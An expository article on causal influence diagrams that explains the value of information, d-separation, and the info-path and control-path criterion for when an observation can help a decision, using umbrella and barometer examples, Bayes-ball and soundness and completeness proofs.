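# Info paths and control paths in causal graphs

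## Decision problems as graphs, and the value of an observation

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem. Its nodes stand for uncertain events, the choices open to a decision-maker (the agent) and the payoffs the agent cares about, and its arrows show how these depend on one another. Analysts use influence diagrams to find the best choice and to determine whether the agent would benefit from learning some fact before choosing. Two kinds of path are relevant to whether the agent would benefit. Along an info path, the fact is informative about a payoff, and along a control path, the decision affects that same payoff.

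Influence diagrams date from the mid-1970s, as Howard and Matheson recall in *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), and they replaced decision trees, which were awkward to handle. In a tree, each possible course of events has its own branch, and the analyst finds its probability by multiplying the values along the branch, as Howard and Matheson do in *Influence Diagrams* (2005). A tree with two kinds of weather, two instrument readings and two choices therefore has eight endpoints, and each further two-valued event doubles that number but adds only one node to a diagram.

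### Nodes, arrows and policies

The graph is directed and acyclic, meaning that every edge is an arrow and no route along the arrows leads from a node back to itself. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the nodes into chance nodes, decision nodes and utility nodes (the payoffs), and allows no arrow to leave a utility node. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (Shachter, 2013) draws the three types as ovals, rectangles and diamonds, respectively. If an arrow goes from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. A node's descendants are all the nodes that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

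An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means that the probabilities at that node depend on the parent. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent knows the parent's value when choosing. The parents of a decision are its observations, or its context. A decision's descendants cannot be among its observations because, as Shachter points out, the decision can affect its descendants, and an arrow from one of them back to the decision would create a cycle.

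Influence diagrams do not in general have a causal meaning, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) note in *Agent Incentives*. They call one a *causal* influence diagram when its arrows reflect the causal structure of the environment. In a causal diagram, an arrow into a utility node means that the variable directly influences the value there (*A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, 2026). The causal reading is optional for questions about observing a variable, as Everitt and colleagues also note, but necessary for questions about changing one.

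Take a person in a windowless room who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The diagram has four nodes:

- $W$, the weather outside, wet or dry;
- $B$, the reading of a barometer on the wall, also wet or dry;
- $D$, the decision to carry the umbrella or leave it;
- $U$, the payoff.

The arrows are $W \to B$, because the barometer responds to the weather; $B \to D$, because the person can read the barometer; and $W \to U$ and $D \to U$, because the payoff depends on both the weather and the umbrella. There is no arrow from $W$ to $D$ because the person cannot see outside.

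A model adds numbers to this graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues define a model as the graph, a finite set of possible values for each node, and a probability distribution for each chance and utility node conditional on its parents. Such a model is *compatible* with the graph. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) makes the same distinction between the graph and its "numerical specification". The modeller doesn't give the decision node a distribution, because the agent chooses it.

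In one model on the umbrella graph, the weather is wet with probability 0.5, and the barometer agrees with the weather with probability 0.8, whether it is wet or dry. The payoff is 1 for taking an umbrella in the wet or not taking one in the dry, and 0 otherwise. Other models have the same four arrows, including one with a broken barometer that agrees with the weather half the time and one with different payoffs.

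A policy is a rule that picks the decision from the values of its observations, possibly with some randomness. (Where a problem has several decisions, a policy has one rule for each.) Writing $\pi(d \mid b)$ for the probability that the agent chooses $d$ after reading $b$, and $u(d,w)$ for the payoff, the expected utility of a policy in the umbrella problem is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \sum_{w,b,d} P(w)\,P(b \mid w)\,\pi(d \mid b)\,u(d,w).$$

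An optimal policy maximises expected utility, or the expected sum of utilities if the diagram has several utility nodes. With one two-valued observation and two options, there are four deterministic policies. Following the barometer gives an expected utility of 0.8, going against it gives 0.2, and always or never carrying the umbrella gives 0.5. A randomised policy gives a weighted average of these four values, so none does better than 0.8. The number of deterministic policies grows very fast with the number of observations. With two options and $n$ two-valued observations there are $2^{2^n}$, which is 16 for two observations and 256 for three.

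### What an observation is worth

Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966. In the form that van Merwijk and colleagues give it, one takes a variable $X$ that is not a descendant of the decision $D$ and compares two versions of the model, one with the information link from $X$ to $D$ and one without it:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U \text{ with } X \to D] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U \text{ without } X \to D].$$

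The agent re-optimises in each version, just as someone who loses a barometer switches to the best policy still available. In the umbrella problem, the best policy earns 0.8 with the barometer and 0.5 without it, so the barometer is worth $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$.

The definition also applies to a variable that the agent does not yet observe. Suppose the person could open the door and look at the weather. We represent this by adding the arrow $W \to D$. The person can then match the umbrella decision to the weather every time, for an expected utility of 1. Looking outside is worth $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ to someone who already has the barometer.

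| The agent observes | A best policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always carry the umbrella | 0.5 |
| $B$ | Go along with the barometer | 0.8 |
| $W$ | Fit the weather | 1 |
| $W$ and $B$ | Fit the weather, ignore the barometer | 1 |

The same look outside is worth 0.5 to someone without a barometer, while a barometer is worth nothing to someone who has already looked outside. The value of an observation therefore depends on the decision it informs and on what else the agent observes when making that decision. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* (artint.info) gives a fire-alarm example. Knowing whether someone has tampered with the alarm is worth 1.3 for the decision whether to call for help, but 1.7 if the agent learns this before deciding whether to check for smoke and still knows it when deciding whether to call.

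For a single agent, the value of information is never negative. The agent can ignore what it observes, so every policy available without the observation is still available with it, and the first maximum in the formula covers at least as many policies as the second. With a second player, the value can be negative. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) mentions two-player games in which better recall hurts. A noisy sensor of a variable cannot be worth more than perfect knowledge of it for the same decision. In artint.info's umbrella problem, where the agent starts with a weather forecast, perfect knowledge of the weather raises the best expected utility from 77 to 91, so no improved forecast could be worth more than 14.

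These are amounts of utility. If utility is not already in dollars, one can convert the two maxima to dollars and subtract, but Shachter cautions that the difference only approximates the monetary value of the information.

An observation is *material* in a given model if its value of information is above zero, meaning that the agent can't do as well without the information link. Shachter (2016), in *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, treats materiality as one of three senses in which variables in a decision problem can depend on each other. In this sense, observing the variable affects the choice and improves it.

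An observation can be informative without being material. Suppose the barometer is as accurate as before, but the payoff for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is −9. After a dry reading, the chance of rain is still 0.2, so the expected payoff is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-9) = -1$ for leaving the umbrella behind and $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$ for carrying it. A wet reading favors carrying it even more. The barometer therefore has zero value, because the person carries the umbrella whatever the reading.

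### Active and blocked paths

An observation cannot help an agent if it gives no information about any payoff. To apply this fact without numbers, we need to tell from the graph whether one variable can be informative about another, given what the agent already knows. We do this by checking the paths between the two variables. A path is a sequence of nodes in which each node is joined to the next by an arrow pointing in either direction. At each interior node, the two neighbouring arrows on the path form one of three patterns.

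In a *chain*, $A \to M \to C$, information about $A$ can help predict $C$ until someone learns the value of $M$. Rain wets the road and a wet road lengthens braking distances, but a driver who already knows how wet the road is learns nothing more about braking distances from hearing that it rained.

A *fork*, $A \leftarrow M \to C$, behaves the same way. A power cut stops both the lamp and the fridge, so a dead lamp is a reason to worry about the fridge, but someone who already knows about the power cut learns nothing more about the fridge from the lamp.

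A *collider*, $A \to M \leftarrow C$, has both arrows pointing into the middle node. Unlike the other structures, it blocks the path until the middle node is observed. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are independent, but once the car fails to start, finding petrol in the tank makes a flat battery more likely. Observing a consequence of the common effect also opens the path. A colleague who knows only that the driver came in late has some evidence that the car failed, so the two causes become dependent for that colleague too.

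The exact rule puts these cases together. A set of nodes $Z$ *blocks* a path if at least one of the following holds:

1. the path contains a chain $A \to M \to C$ or a fork $A \leftarrow M \to C$ whose middle node $M$ is in $Z$;
2. the path contains a collider $A \to M \leftarrow C$ such that neither $M$ nor any descendant of $M$ is in $Z$.

A path that $Z$ does not block is *active* given $Z$. For disjoint sets of nodes $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, the set $Z$ *d-separates* $X$ from $Y$, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$, if it blocks every path between a node in $X$ and a node in $Y$. Blocking a path at one node is enough, but every path must be blocked. A node is a collider only relative to a path, so the same node can be a collider on one path and the middle of a chain on another.

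*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) gives an example that uses both clauses. Node 2 has arrows to nodes 3 and 4, which both have arrows to node 5, and node 5 has an arrow to node 6. Given node 2 alone, nodes 3 and 4 are d-separated, because node 2 blocks the fork between them and the collider at node 5 blocks the other path. If node 6 is also known, the path through node 5 becomes active, because node 6 is a descendant of the collider.

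The link between this rule and probability is a theorem. Suppose a distribution fits the graph, in the sense that it is a product of one factor for each variable given its parents,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

The d-separation test is sound, meaning that if $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$, then $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ in every distribution that fits the graph. It is also complete, meaning that if $Z$ does not d-separate them, they are dependent given $Z$ in at least one such distribution. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, give a stronger version of completeness, in which a single distribution has exactly the independencies that the graph displays. Geiger and colleagues give an algorithm for the test whose running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows.

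The theorem also covers influence diagrams, because a policy supplies the one distribution missing from the model and so makes the diagram an ordinary network of random variables. In the umbrella graph, two paths join the barometer to the payoff, $B \to D \to U$ and $B \leftarrow W \to U$. Conditioning on the decision $D$ blocks the first, but the second is active as long as the weather $W$ is unknown. Once the person has looked outside, $W$ is known and blocks the second path. The new arrow $W \to D$ creates two more paths, $B \leftarrow W \to D \to U$ and $B \to D \leftarrow W \to U$. Knowing $D$ opens the collider in the latter, but $W$ blocks both paths. The table's value of zero for the barometer when the door is open therefore doesn't depend on the particular numbers 0.5 and 0.8.

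### What the graph alone can settle

An analyst often knows the graph of a decision problem but not its probabilities or utilities. What can the analyst conclude about the value of an observation from the graph alone?

In *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, Poh (2013) ranks chance variables by the value of perfect information about each, using their positions in a diagram instead of numerical computation. Berker and colleagues use more of the model. They fix a decision tree and its chance probabilities, leave the payoffs open, and ask for the largest factor by which extra information could multiply the agent's best expected payoff, over all non-negative payoffs. For a buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one, with both equally likely, a perfect inspection can at most double the best expected payoff. The umbrella problem without the barometer has the same structure,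 and looking outside reaches this maximum by raising the best expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. The factor can be hard to compute even for an agent who forgets nothing, because deciding whether the factor for perfect information reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all such problems.

Given only the graph, an observation's value is either zero in every model or positive in some model. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives about the smallest example of each. Suppose an agent observes $Z$ and makes a decision $D$, which affects an outcome $Y$. If the only arrows are $Z \to D$ and $D \to Y$, then $Z$ does not affect the outcome once the decision is made, so some optimal rule ignores $Z$ and observing it is worth zero in every model. If there is also an arrow $Z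 \to Y$, the observation has positive value in some model. For example, if $Z$ is a fair coin flip and the agent wins 1 for calling it correctly and 0 otherwise, seeing the coin raises the best expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so the observation is worth 0.5.

The first answer can be useful before anyone has numbers. It lets an agent search among fewer rules. In the first graph, with two-valued variables, there are two choices for $D$ but four deterministic ways to let $D$ depend on $Z$. Carey and colleagues also give the case of a recruiter who sees a candidate's gender. If the first graph is right, the recruiter can do as well as possible without treating men and women differently.

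No graph can guarantee that an observation has positive value in every model, because a modeller can always make the payoffs constant, and then nothing is worth observing. The strongest positive claim a graph can support is therefore that positive value is possible. In the standard terminology, a graph *admits* a property if at least one model compatible with the graph has it. The umbrella graph admits positive value of information for the barometer because the barometer is worth 0.3 in one compatible model. The models with the broken barometer and the −9 payoff do not contradict this.

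Showing that a graph does not admit value for an observation requires an argument that covers every compatible model, which the soundness of d-separation can supply. Showing that a graph does admit value requires constructing a decision problem in which the agent does worse without the observation. An active path is not enough, because it guarantees only that the payoff depends on the observation in some model. As Everitt and colleagues point out, this does not imply that the best attainable expected utility also depends on it.

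## The two paths an observation needs

Carey and colleagues call the two paths the info path and the control path. Both are easiest to define when the agent makes a single decision. If either path is missing, the observation has zero value in every model that fits the graph.

### Definitions

A *control path* is a directed path from the decision $D$ to a utility node. An *info path* for an observation $X$ is a path from $X$ to a utility node $U$ such that

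1. there is a control path from $D$ to $U$, and
2. the path from $X$ to $U$ is active given $D$ and all of the agent's observations other than $X$.

The two paths must therefore end at the same utility node. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) calls the same pair a frontdoor and a backdoor supporting path.

Let $\mathrm{Pa}(D)$ be the set of observations and $\mathbf{U}_D$ the set of utility nodes that descend from $D$. Then $X$ has an info path exactly when

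$$X \not\perp \mathbf{U}_D \;\mid\; \{D\} \cup \mathrm{Pa}(D) \setminus \{X\}.$$

An observation with an info path is *requisite*, and one without is *nonrequisite*. The same words apply to its information link $X \to D$.

A control path has to follow the arrows, because a decision can only change its descendants, but an info path can run against them. In the umbrella graph, the control path is $D \to U$ and the barometer's info path is $B \leftarrow W \to U$. The barometer's reading is informative about the payoff because the weather influences both, even though the barometer doesn't cause the payoff.

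The conditioning set in the formula includes $D$ because an agent compares options by working out the expected payoff of each with $D$ fixed at that option. Without $D$ in the set, the path $X \to D \to U$ would be active, and every observation would count as requisite whenever the decision affected a payoff. The set includes the other observations because only information beyond what they already provide can improve the choice.

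The conditioning set leaves out $X$ because the question is what $X$ would add. Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 criterion conditions on all the observations, including $X$. Everitt and colleagues point out that, taken literally, this criterion misses useful observations, since learning $X$ adds nothing for someone who already knows $X$.

An info path never passes through the decision $D$. Conditioning on $D$ alone would open a path on which $D$ is a collider, such as $X \to D \leftarrow Y \to U$, but any such $Y$ is another observation, and the agent's knowledge of $Y$ blocks the path.

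### Four cases

In Carey and colleagues' graph of the recruiter, $Z$ is the candidate's gender, and the only arrows are $Z \to D$ and $D \to U$. There is a control path, but $Z$ has no info path because its only path to $U$ goes through $D$.

An observation can lose its info path when the agent learns something else, as the barometer does once the person has looked outside. In a similar example from the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a system recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system sees a step count, which depends on the user's physical activity, and a noisy estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. The estimate is informative about physical activity but adds nothing to the step count, so it is nonrequisite. If the system lost access to the step count, the estimate would become requisite. Whether an observation is requisite therefore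 depends on what else the agent observes, and a nonrequisite observation can still be informative.

Suppose a person reads a message about a savings bonus and then chooses between tea and coffee. The bonus is worth 100 or 0 with equal probability and goes into one utility node, $U_1$. The drink goes into another, $U_2$, and is worth 3 for tea and 2 for coffee. The message has an active path to $U_1$, and the decision has a control path to $U_2$, but no utility node has both. The best expected total is $50 + 3 = 53$ with or without the message.

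This conclusion depends on the payoffs being separate. If good news made coffee more enjoyable, the graph would need an arrow from the message to $U_2$, and the message would have an info path. It would also have one if the modeller merged the two payoffs into a single node with the message and the drink as parents, because that graph allows models in which the message and the drink interact. Drawing separate utility nodes assumes that total utility is the sum of the two payoffs.

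The last case has an info path with a collider. Suppose the barometer runs on a battery, $V$, which is either charged or flat. The battery affects the reading, $V \to B$, but has nothing to do with the weather. Someone who sees only the battery learns nothing about rain, since the unobserved collider $B$ blocks the path $V \to B \leftarrow W \to U$. Seeing the reading as well opens the collider, which makes the path an info path.

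For example, let the battery be charged with probability 0.6. A charged barometer is always right, and a flat one shows "wet" or "dry" at random, so the reading still agrees with the weather with probability $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Let the payoff for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella be −1. The other payoffs are the same as in the original umbrella model.

| The agent observes | A best policy | Expected utility |
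|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only $V$ | Always carry the umbrella | 0.5 |
| $B$ | Go along with the barometer | 0.7 |
| $B$ and $V$ | Go along with it if charged, carry the umbrella if flat | 0.8 |

Observing the battery is worth 0.1 to someone who can read the barometer and nothing to someone who can't. This is the reverse of the barometer and the weather, where one observation made the other useless.

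The 0.1 also depends on the payoffs. If getting caught in the rain has a payoff of 0 instead of −1, as in the original model, then both options yield 0.5 when the battery is flat. The person loses nothing by following the random reading, so checking the battery has no value despite its info path.

### Searching for info paths

In a large graph it is slow to check every path by hand, and it's easy to miss one that turns around at an observed collider. Shachter, in *Bayes-Ball* (1998), gives an algorithm that finds all the requisite observations in one sweep. An imaginary ball starts at each utility node that descends from $D$, as if it had just arrived there from a child, and moves along the arrows in either direction according to these rules:

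| Node the ball reaches | Ball comes from a child | Ball comes from a parent |
|---|---|---|
| A node whose value the agent doesn't know | Goes on to all parents and back to all children | Goes on to all children |
| An observation, or the decision | Stops | Bounces back to all parents |

The search ignores information links. An observation is requisite if the ball reaches it.

The rules restate the definition of an active path. In a chain or a fork, the ball passes through an unobserved node and is stopped by an observed one. At a collider, a ball arriving from one parent can reach the other only by bouncing off the collider, if the agent observes it, or off an observed descendant of the collider.

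With the barometer and its battery both observed, the search runs as follows:

1. The ball starts at $U$ and goes to its parents, $D$ and $W$. It stops at $D$.
2. The agent doesn't know $W$, so the ball bounces back from there to $W$'s children, including $B$.
3. $B$ is an observation and the ball has come from a parent, so it bounces up to $B$'s parents, including $V$.
4. $V$ is an observation and the ball has come from a child, so it stops.

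The ball has reached both $B$ and $V$, so both are requisite. Its route to $V$, read backwards, is the info path $V \to B \leftarrow W \to U$. If the person can also see the weather, the ball stops at $W$ and never reaches $B$ or $V$.

One search is enough for all observations, even though the definition of an info path leaves each observation $X$ out of its own conditioning set. This is because, as Shachter notes, whether the ball reaches a node depends only on the nodes before it. Making $X$ known or unknown changes where the ball goes next, but not whether it gets to $X$. The ball needs to use each arrow at most once in each direction, so the running time grows at most linearly with the size of the graph.

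Shachter adds a rule for unobserved nodes that are exact functions of their parents, such as a prize that depends only on how two coins land. The ball passes through such a node but never bounces back to its children. An agent who knows the values of all the parents can work out the node's value, so the rule can show that further observations are unnecessary.

Shachter's main example is an experiment. The agent wants to choose an act whose benefit depends on an unknown state of the world. History and the result of an experiment each give some information about the state, and the result also depends on how the agent designed the experiment. When the agent acts, the requisite observations are the history, the result and the design. Like the battery, the design is uninformative about the state on its own, but the agent needs it to interpret the result. If the agent can observe the state directly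 before acting, the state is the only requisite observation.

### Variables the agent does not yet observe

The same test works for a variable $X$ that the agent can't currently see, as long as $X$ is not a descendant of $D$. One adds only the arrow $X \to D$ and checks whether $X$ is requisite in the new graph. In the original umbrella problem, adding $W \to D$ makes the weather an observation with the info path $W \to U$, so the graph allows looking outside to have value.

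The new arrow cannot create an info path where $X$ had no active path before. A path that starts with $X \to D$ is blocked either at $D$ or at the next observation. The arrow also makes $D$ a descendant of $X$, which can open a collider upstream of $X$, but then $X$ already had an active path straight back up to the collider and on to the payoff. An analyst can therefore run the test on the original graph, and one Bayes-ball search covers the unobserved variables as well.

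But the results for single variables may not hold for combinations. If a person can see neither the barometer nor its battery, the battery has no info path, but it gets one as soon as the person can read the barometer. Anyone deciding which sensors to buy should therefore repeat the test after adding each one.

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper suggests that when a variable the agent can't see has an info path, the agent may try to infer it from things it does see, as the calorie system infers physical activity from steps. Where the graph is only an approximation, the agent may also find a way to observe the variable directly, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

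The paper applies this idea to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the admission rate was higher for men than for women, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Suppose two hypothetical universities both look at an applicant's choice of department. The first wants to fill each department with the right number of students. If gender affects that goal only through department choice, observing the choice blocks the path, so gender has no info path. The second covertly wants to change the balance of men and women. Gender then affects the payoff directly, so it has an info path, and the university may be using department choice as a proxy for it. The causal route from gender to admission is the same at both universities, and only their objectives differ. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on objectives is a weakness of the method, because an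 outsider may not be able to find out a university's objectives.

### Why an observation is worthless without both paths

To prove the criterion *sound*, we must show that if there is no control path, or if $X$ has no info path, then $X$ has zero value of information in every model compatible with the graph.

A node's distribution depends only on how that node and its ancestors work, so the agent's policy has no effect on a utility node that does not descend from $D$. Let $c$ be the expected sum of all such utilities, which is the same under every policy. If there is no control path, no utility node descends from $D$, so every policy has expected total utility $c$ and no observation can help.

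Now suppose that there is a control path but that $X$ has no info path. Let $o$ stand for the values of the other observations and $x$ for the value of $X$. For each option $d$, let $q(d,o,x)$ be the expected sum of the utilities downstream of $D$, given that option and those values. This number does not depend on the policy, because it takes both the option and the context as given. Since $X$ has no info path, $D$ and the other observations d-separate it from every downstream utility node. By the soundness of d-separation, those utilities are independent of $X$ given $d$ and $o$, so $x$ drops out and we can write $q(d,o)$. The expected utility of a policy $\pi$ is then

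$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total utility}] = c + \sum_{o,x} P(o,x) \sum_d \pi(d \mid o,x)\, q(d,o).$$

The probabilities $P(o,x)$ don't depend on the policy either, because the agent's observations are not descendants of its decision. The inner sum is a weighted average of the numbers $q(d,o)$, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The agent reaches that maximum in every context by choosing an option with the highest $q(d,o)$. This rule doesn't use $x$, so the agent can still follow it after the link $X \to D$ is removed. The two maxima in the definition of the value of information are therefore equal, and their difference is zero.

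Another way to see this is to take any optimal policy that uses $X$ and have the agent act as if $X$ always had some fixed value. Someone who has seen the weather could pretend that the barometer is stuck on "dry" and take the action the policy assigns to that reading and the actual weather. Everitt and colleagues build their proof this way, with one fixed value for all contexts. But if the barometer is never wrong, a dry reading in wet weather has probability zero, and an optimal policy may assign a bad action to it. The pretended value should therefore be one that can occur together with the other observations, so it may have to differ between contexts.

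### Ignoring several observations at once

So far, the proof shows that the agent can ignore one nonrequisite observation while keeping the rest. It isn't obvious that the agent can ignore all of them together. Suppose a room has two barometers that always match the weather. Either one is superfluous given the other, but in the original umbrella model, ignoring both would lower the agent's expected utility from 1 to 0.5. Shachter warns of a related trap. If a prize depends on whether two fair coins match, seeing either coin alone gives no information about the prize, but seeing both determines it.

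These are facts about particular probability distributions, and d-separation avoids the problem because it has to hold for every distribution that fits the graph. If the weather has arrows to both barometers, each has an info path even when the agent sees the other, because in some models their errors are independent. Both are therefore requisite. If the second barometer only repeats the first, giving the graph $W \to B_1 \to B_2$, only the first is requisite.

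The general result is the *intersection property* of d-separation. For disjoint sets of nodes $S$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$,

$$\text{if } S \perp X \mid Y \cup Z \ \text{ and } \ S \perp Y \mid X \cup Z, \ \text{ then } \ S \perp X \cup Y \mid Z.$$

To prove it, suppose that the conclusion is false, so that some path from $S$ to $X \cup Y$ is active given $Z$. Consider the part of this path from $S$ to its first node in $X \cup Y$, and suppose that node is in $X$. This part is active given $Z$ and contains no node of $Y$. Adding $Y$ to the conditioning set therefore can't block it, because conditioning on nodes outside a path can only open colliders on it. So $S$ has an active path to $X$ given $Y \cup Z$, which contradicts the first assumption. If the path reaches $Y$ first, the same argument contradicts the second.

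Now let $R$ be the set of requisite observations and $N$ the set of nonrequisite ones. Each member of $N$ is d-separated from the downstream utilities given the decision and all the other observations. Applying the intersection property to two members of $N$, then adding a third, and so on, gives

$$N \perp \mathbf{U}_D \mid \{D\} \cup R.$$

The soundness argument then works with the whole set $N$ in place of $X$, and some optimal policy uses only the requisite observations.

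Removing the links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the graph. If a person can see the weather, the barometer and the battery, only the link from the weather remains. The number of deterministic policies falls from 256 to 4, and the best of the four is as good as the best of the 256.

With one decision, a single round of removing nonrequisite observations is enough, because the remaining observations all stay requisite. One of them could lose its info path only if a removed observation had been keeping open a collider on that path. But then the removed observation would have had an active path up to that collider and on to the payoff, so it would have been requisite. With several decisions, the removal may have to be repeated.

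Researchers first developed this criterion to save computation. In *A Note About Redundancy in Influence Diagrams*, Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998) observed that arrows the solution doesn't need can increase the solving time exponentially, and they gave a graphical criterion for finding and removing them. According to Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper, this criterion covered several decisions but only one utility node. Shachter's Bayes-ball, also from 1998, allows several utility nodes whose values are added, or multiplied if none is negative. When there are several decisions, however, it can keep observations that the agent doesn't need, as Shachter noted in 1999. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001) instead used the d-separation test to remove links one at a time, and the resulting graph is the same whatever the order of removal.

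All of these results show when an analyst can ignore an observation. They do not establish whether every observation that the test does not rule out is material in at least one model.

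## Building a decision problem from the two paths

The criterion is *complete* if the converse also holds, meaning that whenever a decision has a control path and an observation has an info path to the same utility node, the observation has positive value in at least one model on the graph. Proving this requires a way to construct such a model for any graph with the two paths.

### Why an active path is not enough

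If $X$ has an info path to $U$, the completeness of d-separation guarantees only that the payoff depends on $X$ in some model, and observing $X$ may not help the agent in that model. Suppose $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees $X$, sets $D$ to 0 or 1, and receives $U = X + D$. The info path is $X \to U$, and for either choice the payoff is 1 higher when $X$ is 1. But $D = 1$ is always best, so the agent's expected payoff is 1.5 whether or not it observes $X$.

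To see what is missing, let $q(d,o,x)$ again be the expected sum of the utilities downstream of $D$, given the option $d$, the other observations $o$ and the value $x$. An agent who sees $X$ can pick the best option for each $x$. An agent who doesn't see it has to pick one option for all of them. The value of information is therefore

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = \sum_o P(o)\Big[\sum_x P(x \mid o)\,\max_d q(d,o,x) \;-\; \max_d \sum_x P(x \mid o)\,q(d,o,x)\Big].$$

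The bracket is zero exactly when a single option is best for every $x$ that can occur together with $o$. So $X$ has value only if it changes which option is best, and not merely how much the agent earns. Here are three models on the same graph, all with a fair bit $X$:

| Payoff | Expected payoff of $D=0$ and $D=1$ when $X=0$ | The same when $X=1$ | Value of $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$, plus an even bet of 1 if $X=1$ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
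| $X + D$ | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 if $D = X$, otherwise 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |

In the model with the bet, $X$ affects how risky the payoff is but not its average. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper says that a completeness proof needs a difference in conditional expected utility as well as dependence. That condition is too weak, because the model $U = X + D$ meets it even though the best option there is the same for every value of $X$. The construction in their proof, however, does make the best option change with $X$.

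### Nielsen and Jensen's attempt

*Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2013) contains an earlier attempt at a completeness proof, dating from 1999. Nielsen and Jensen wanted to know which past observations an agent has to take into account, because solving a diagram can involve very large tables over those observations. They call an observation *required* for a decision if the optimal strategy depends on its value in some model on the graph.

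Everitt and colleagues find two faults in the attempt. One is that the conditioning set wrongly includes the observation being tested. In their example, a system sees a student's gender and high school, predicts the student's university grade and is rewarded for accuracy. The school affects the student's education, which affects the grade, but the 1999 criterion, read literally, misses the school.

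The argument itself is also faulty. Nielsen and Jensen call a utility function *relevant* for a decision if changing that function alone can change the optimal strategy. According to Everitt and colleagues, Nielsen and Jensen then infer that $X$ is required whenever a relevant utility depends on $X$, given the decision and the observations. But $U = X + D$ is a counterexample. It depends on $X$, and it is relevant because replacing it with $X - D$ would change the best decision from 1 to 0, but its optimal strategy doesn't depend on $X$.

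Their conclusion can still be true of the graph, because another model on it, such as the one with a reward for $D = X$, makes $X$ useful. But the proof doesn't show that every graph with the two paths has such a model. Everitt and colleagues (2019) also doubt whether "required" always means the same as requisite. Ties are one reason for doubt. If utility is constant, every strategy is optimal, including those that depend on a useless observation.

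### The matching game

Suppose first that the info path has no colliders. No arrow leaves a utility node, so the path has to end with an arrow into $U$. It therefore starts from a single source $V$ and follows the arrows outward in both directions:

$$X \dashleftarrow V \dashrightarrow U,$$

where a dashed arrow stands for a directed path of any length. If the info path runs forward from $X$ all the way, then $V$ is $X$ itself.

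Whoever builds the model can choose the possible values, the probabilities and the payoffs, and can let a node ignore any of its parents. Carey and colleagues describe a construction that turns the graph into a guessing game:

1. Let $V$ be a fair bit, and let every other node on the info path before $U$ copy its predecessor, so that $X = V$ and the value of $V$ also reaches $U$.
2. Let the agent choose 0 or 1, and let the nodes on the control path before $U$ copy that choice.
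3. Let $U$ be 1 if the two values that reach it match, and 0 otherwise.
4. Set everything else, including all other utility nodes, to 0.

An agent who sees $X$ can choose $D = X$ and earn 1 every time. None of the other observations is on the info path, because an observed node in a chain or fork would block it. None is on the control path either, because an agent cannot observe the effects of a decision before making it. So the other observations are all constant, and an agent who doesn't see $X$ is right half the time whatever it chooses. The value of observing $X$ is therefore $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

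In the grade example, the info path runs from high school through education and grade to accuracy. The construction has two equally common kinds of school, education and grade follow the kind of school, and the system earns 1 for a correct prediction. Seeing the school is then worth 0.5. The model doesn't have to match real schools, because the claim is only that some model on the graph makes the observation valuable.

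The comparison in step 3 is possible only because both paths end at the same utility node. The person who reads about a savings bonus before choosing between tea and coffee has two separate payoffs, so no utility node can depend on whether the drink matches the message.

### Colliders and the exclusive-or

A collider receives two values but can copy only one of them, so we instead set it to the *exclusive-or* of the two bits, written $\oplus$, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Applying the same bit twice cancels it, so $a \oplus a \oplus b = b$.

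Take the info path $Z \to W \leftarrow V \to U$, and suppose that the agent observes $Z$ and $W$ but not $V$. (These letters no longer stand for the weather or the battery.) Let $Z$ and $V$ be independent fair bits, let $W = Z \oplus V$, and let the payoff be 1 if $D = V$ and 0 otherwise. This is a simple cipher in which $V$ is the message, $Z$ is the key and $W$ is the encrypted message. The agent can decrypt it by choosing $D = Z \oplus W$:

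| Probability | $Z$ | $V$ | $W = Z \oplus V$ | $D = Z \oplus W$ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pair $(Z, W)$ is different in every row, so the two observations together reveal $V$. Neither observation helps on its own. If the agent knows only that $Z = 0$, the top two rows remain, and $V$ is 0 in one and 1 in the other. If the agent knows only that $W = 0$, the top and bottom rows remain, and $V$ can still be either. The same holds for $Z = 1$ and $W = 1$. The best expected payoff is therefore 1 with both observations and 0.5 with one or none. Like the barometer's battery, $Z$ has value only to an agent who also sees the collider.

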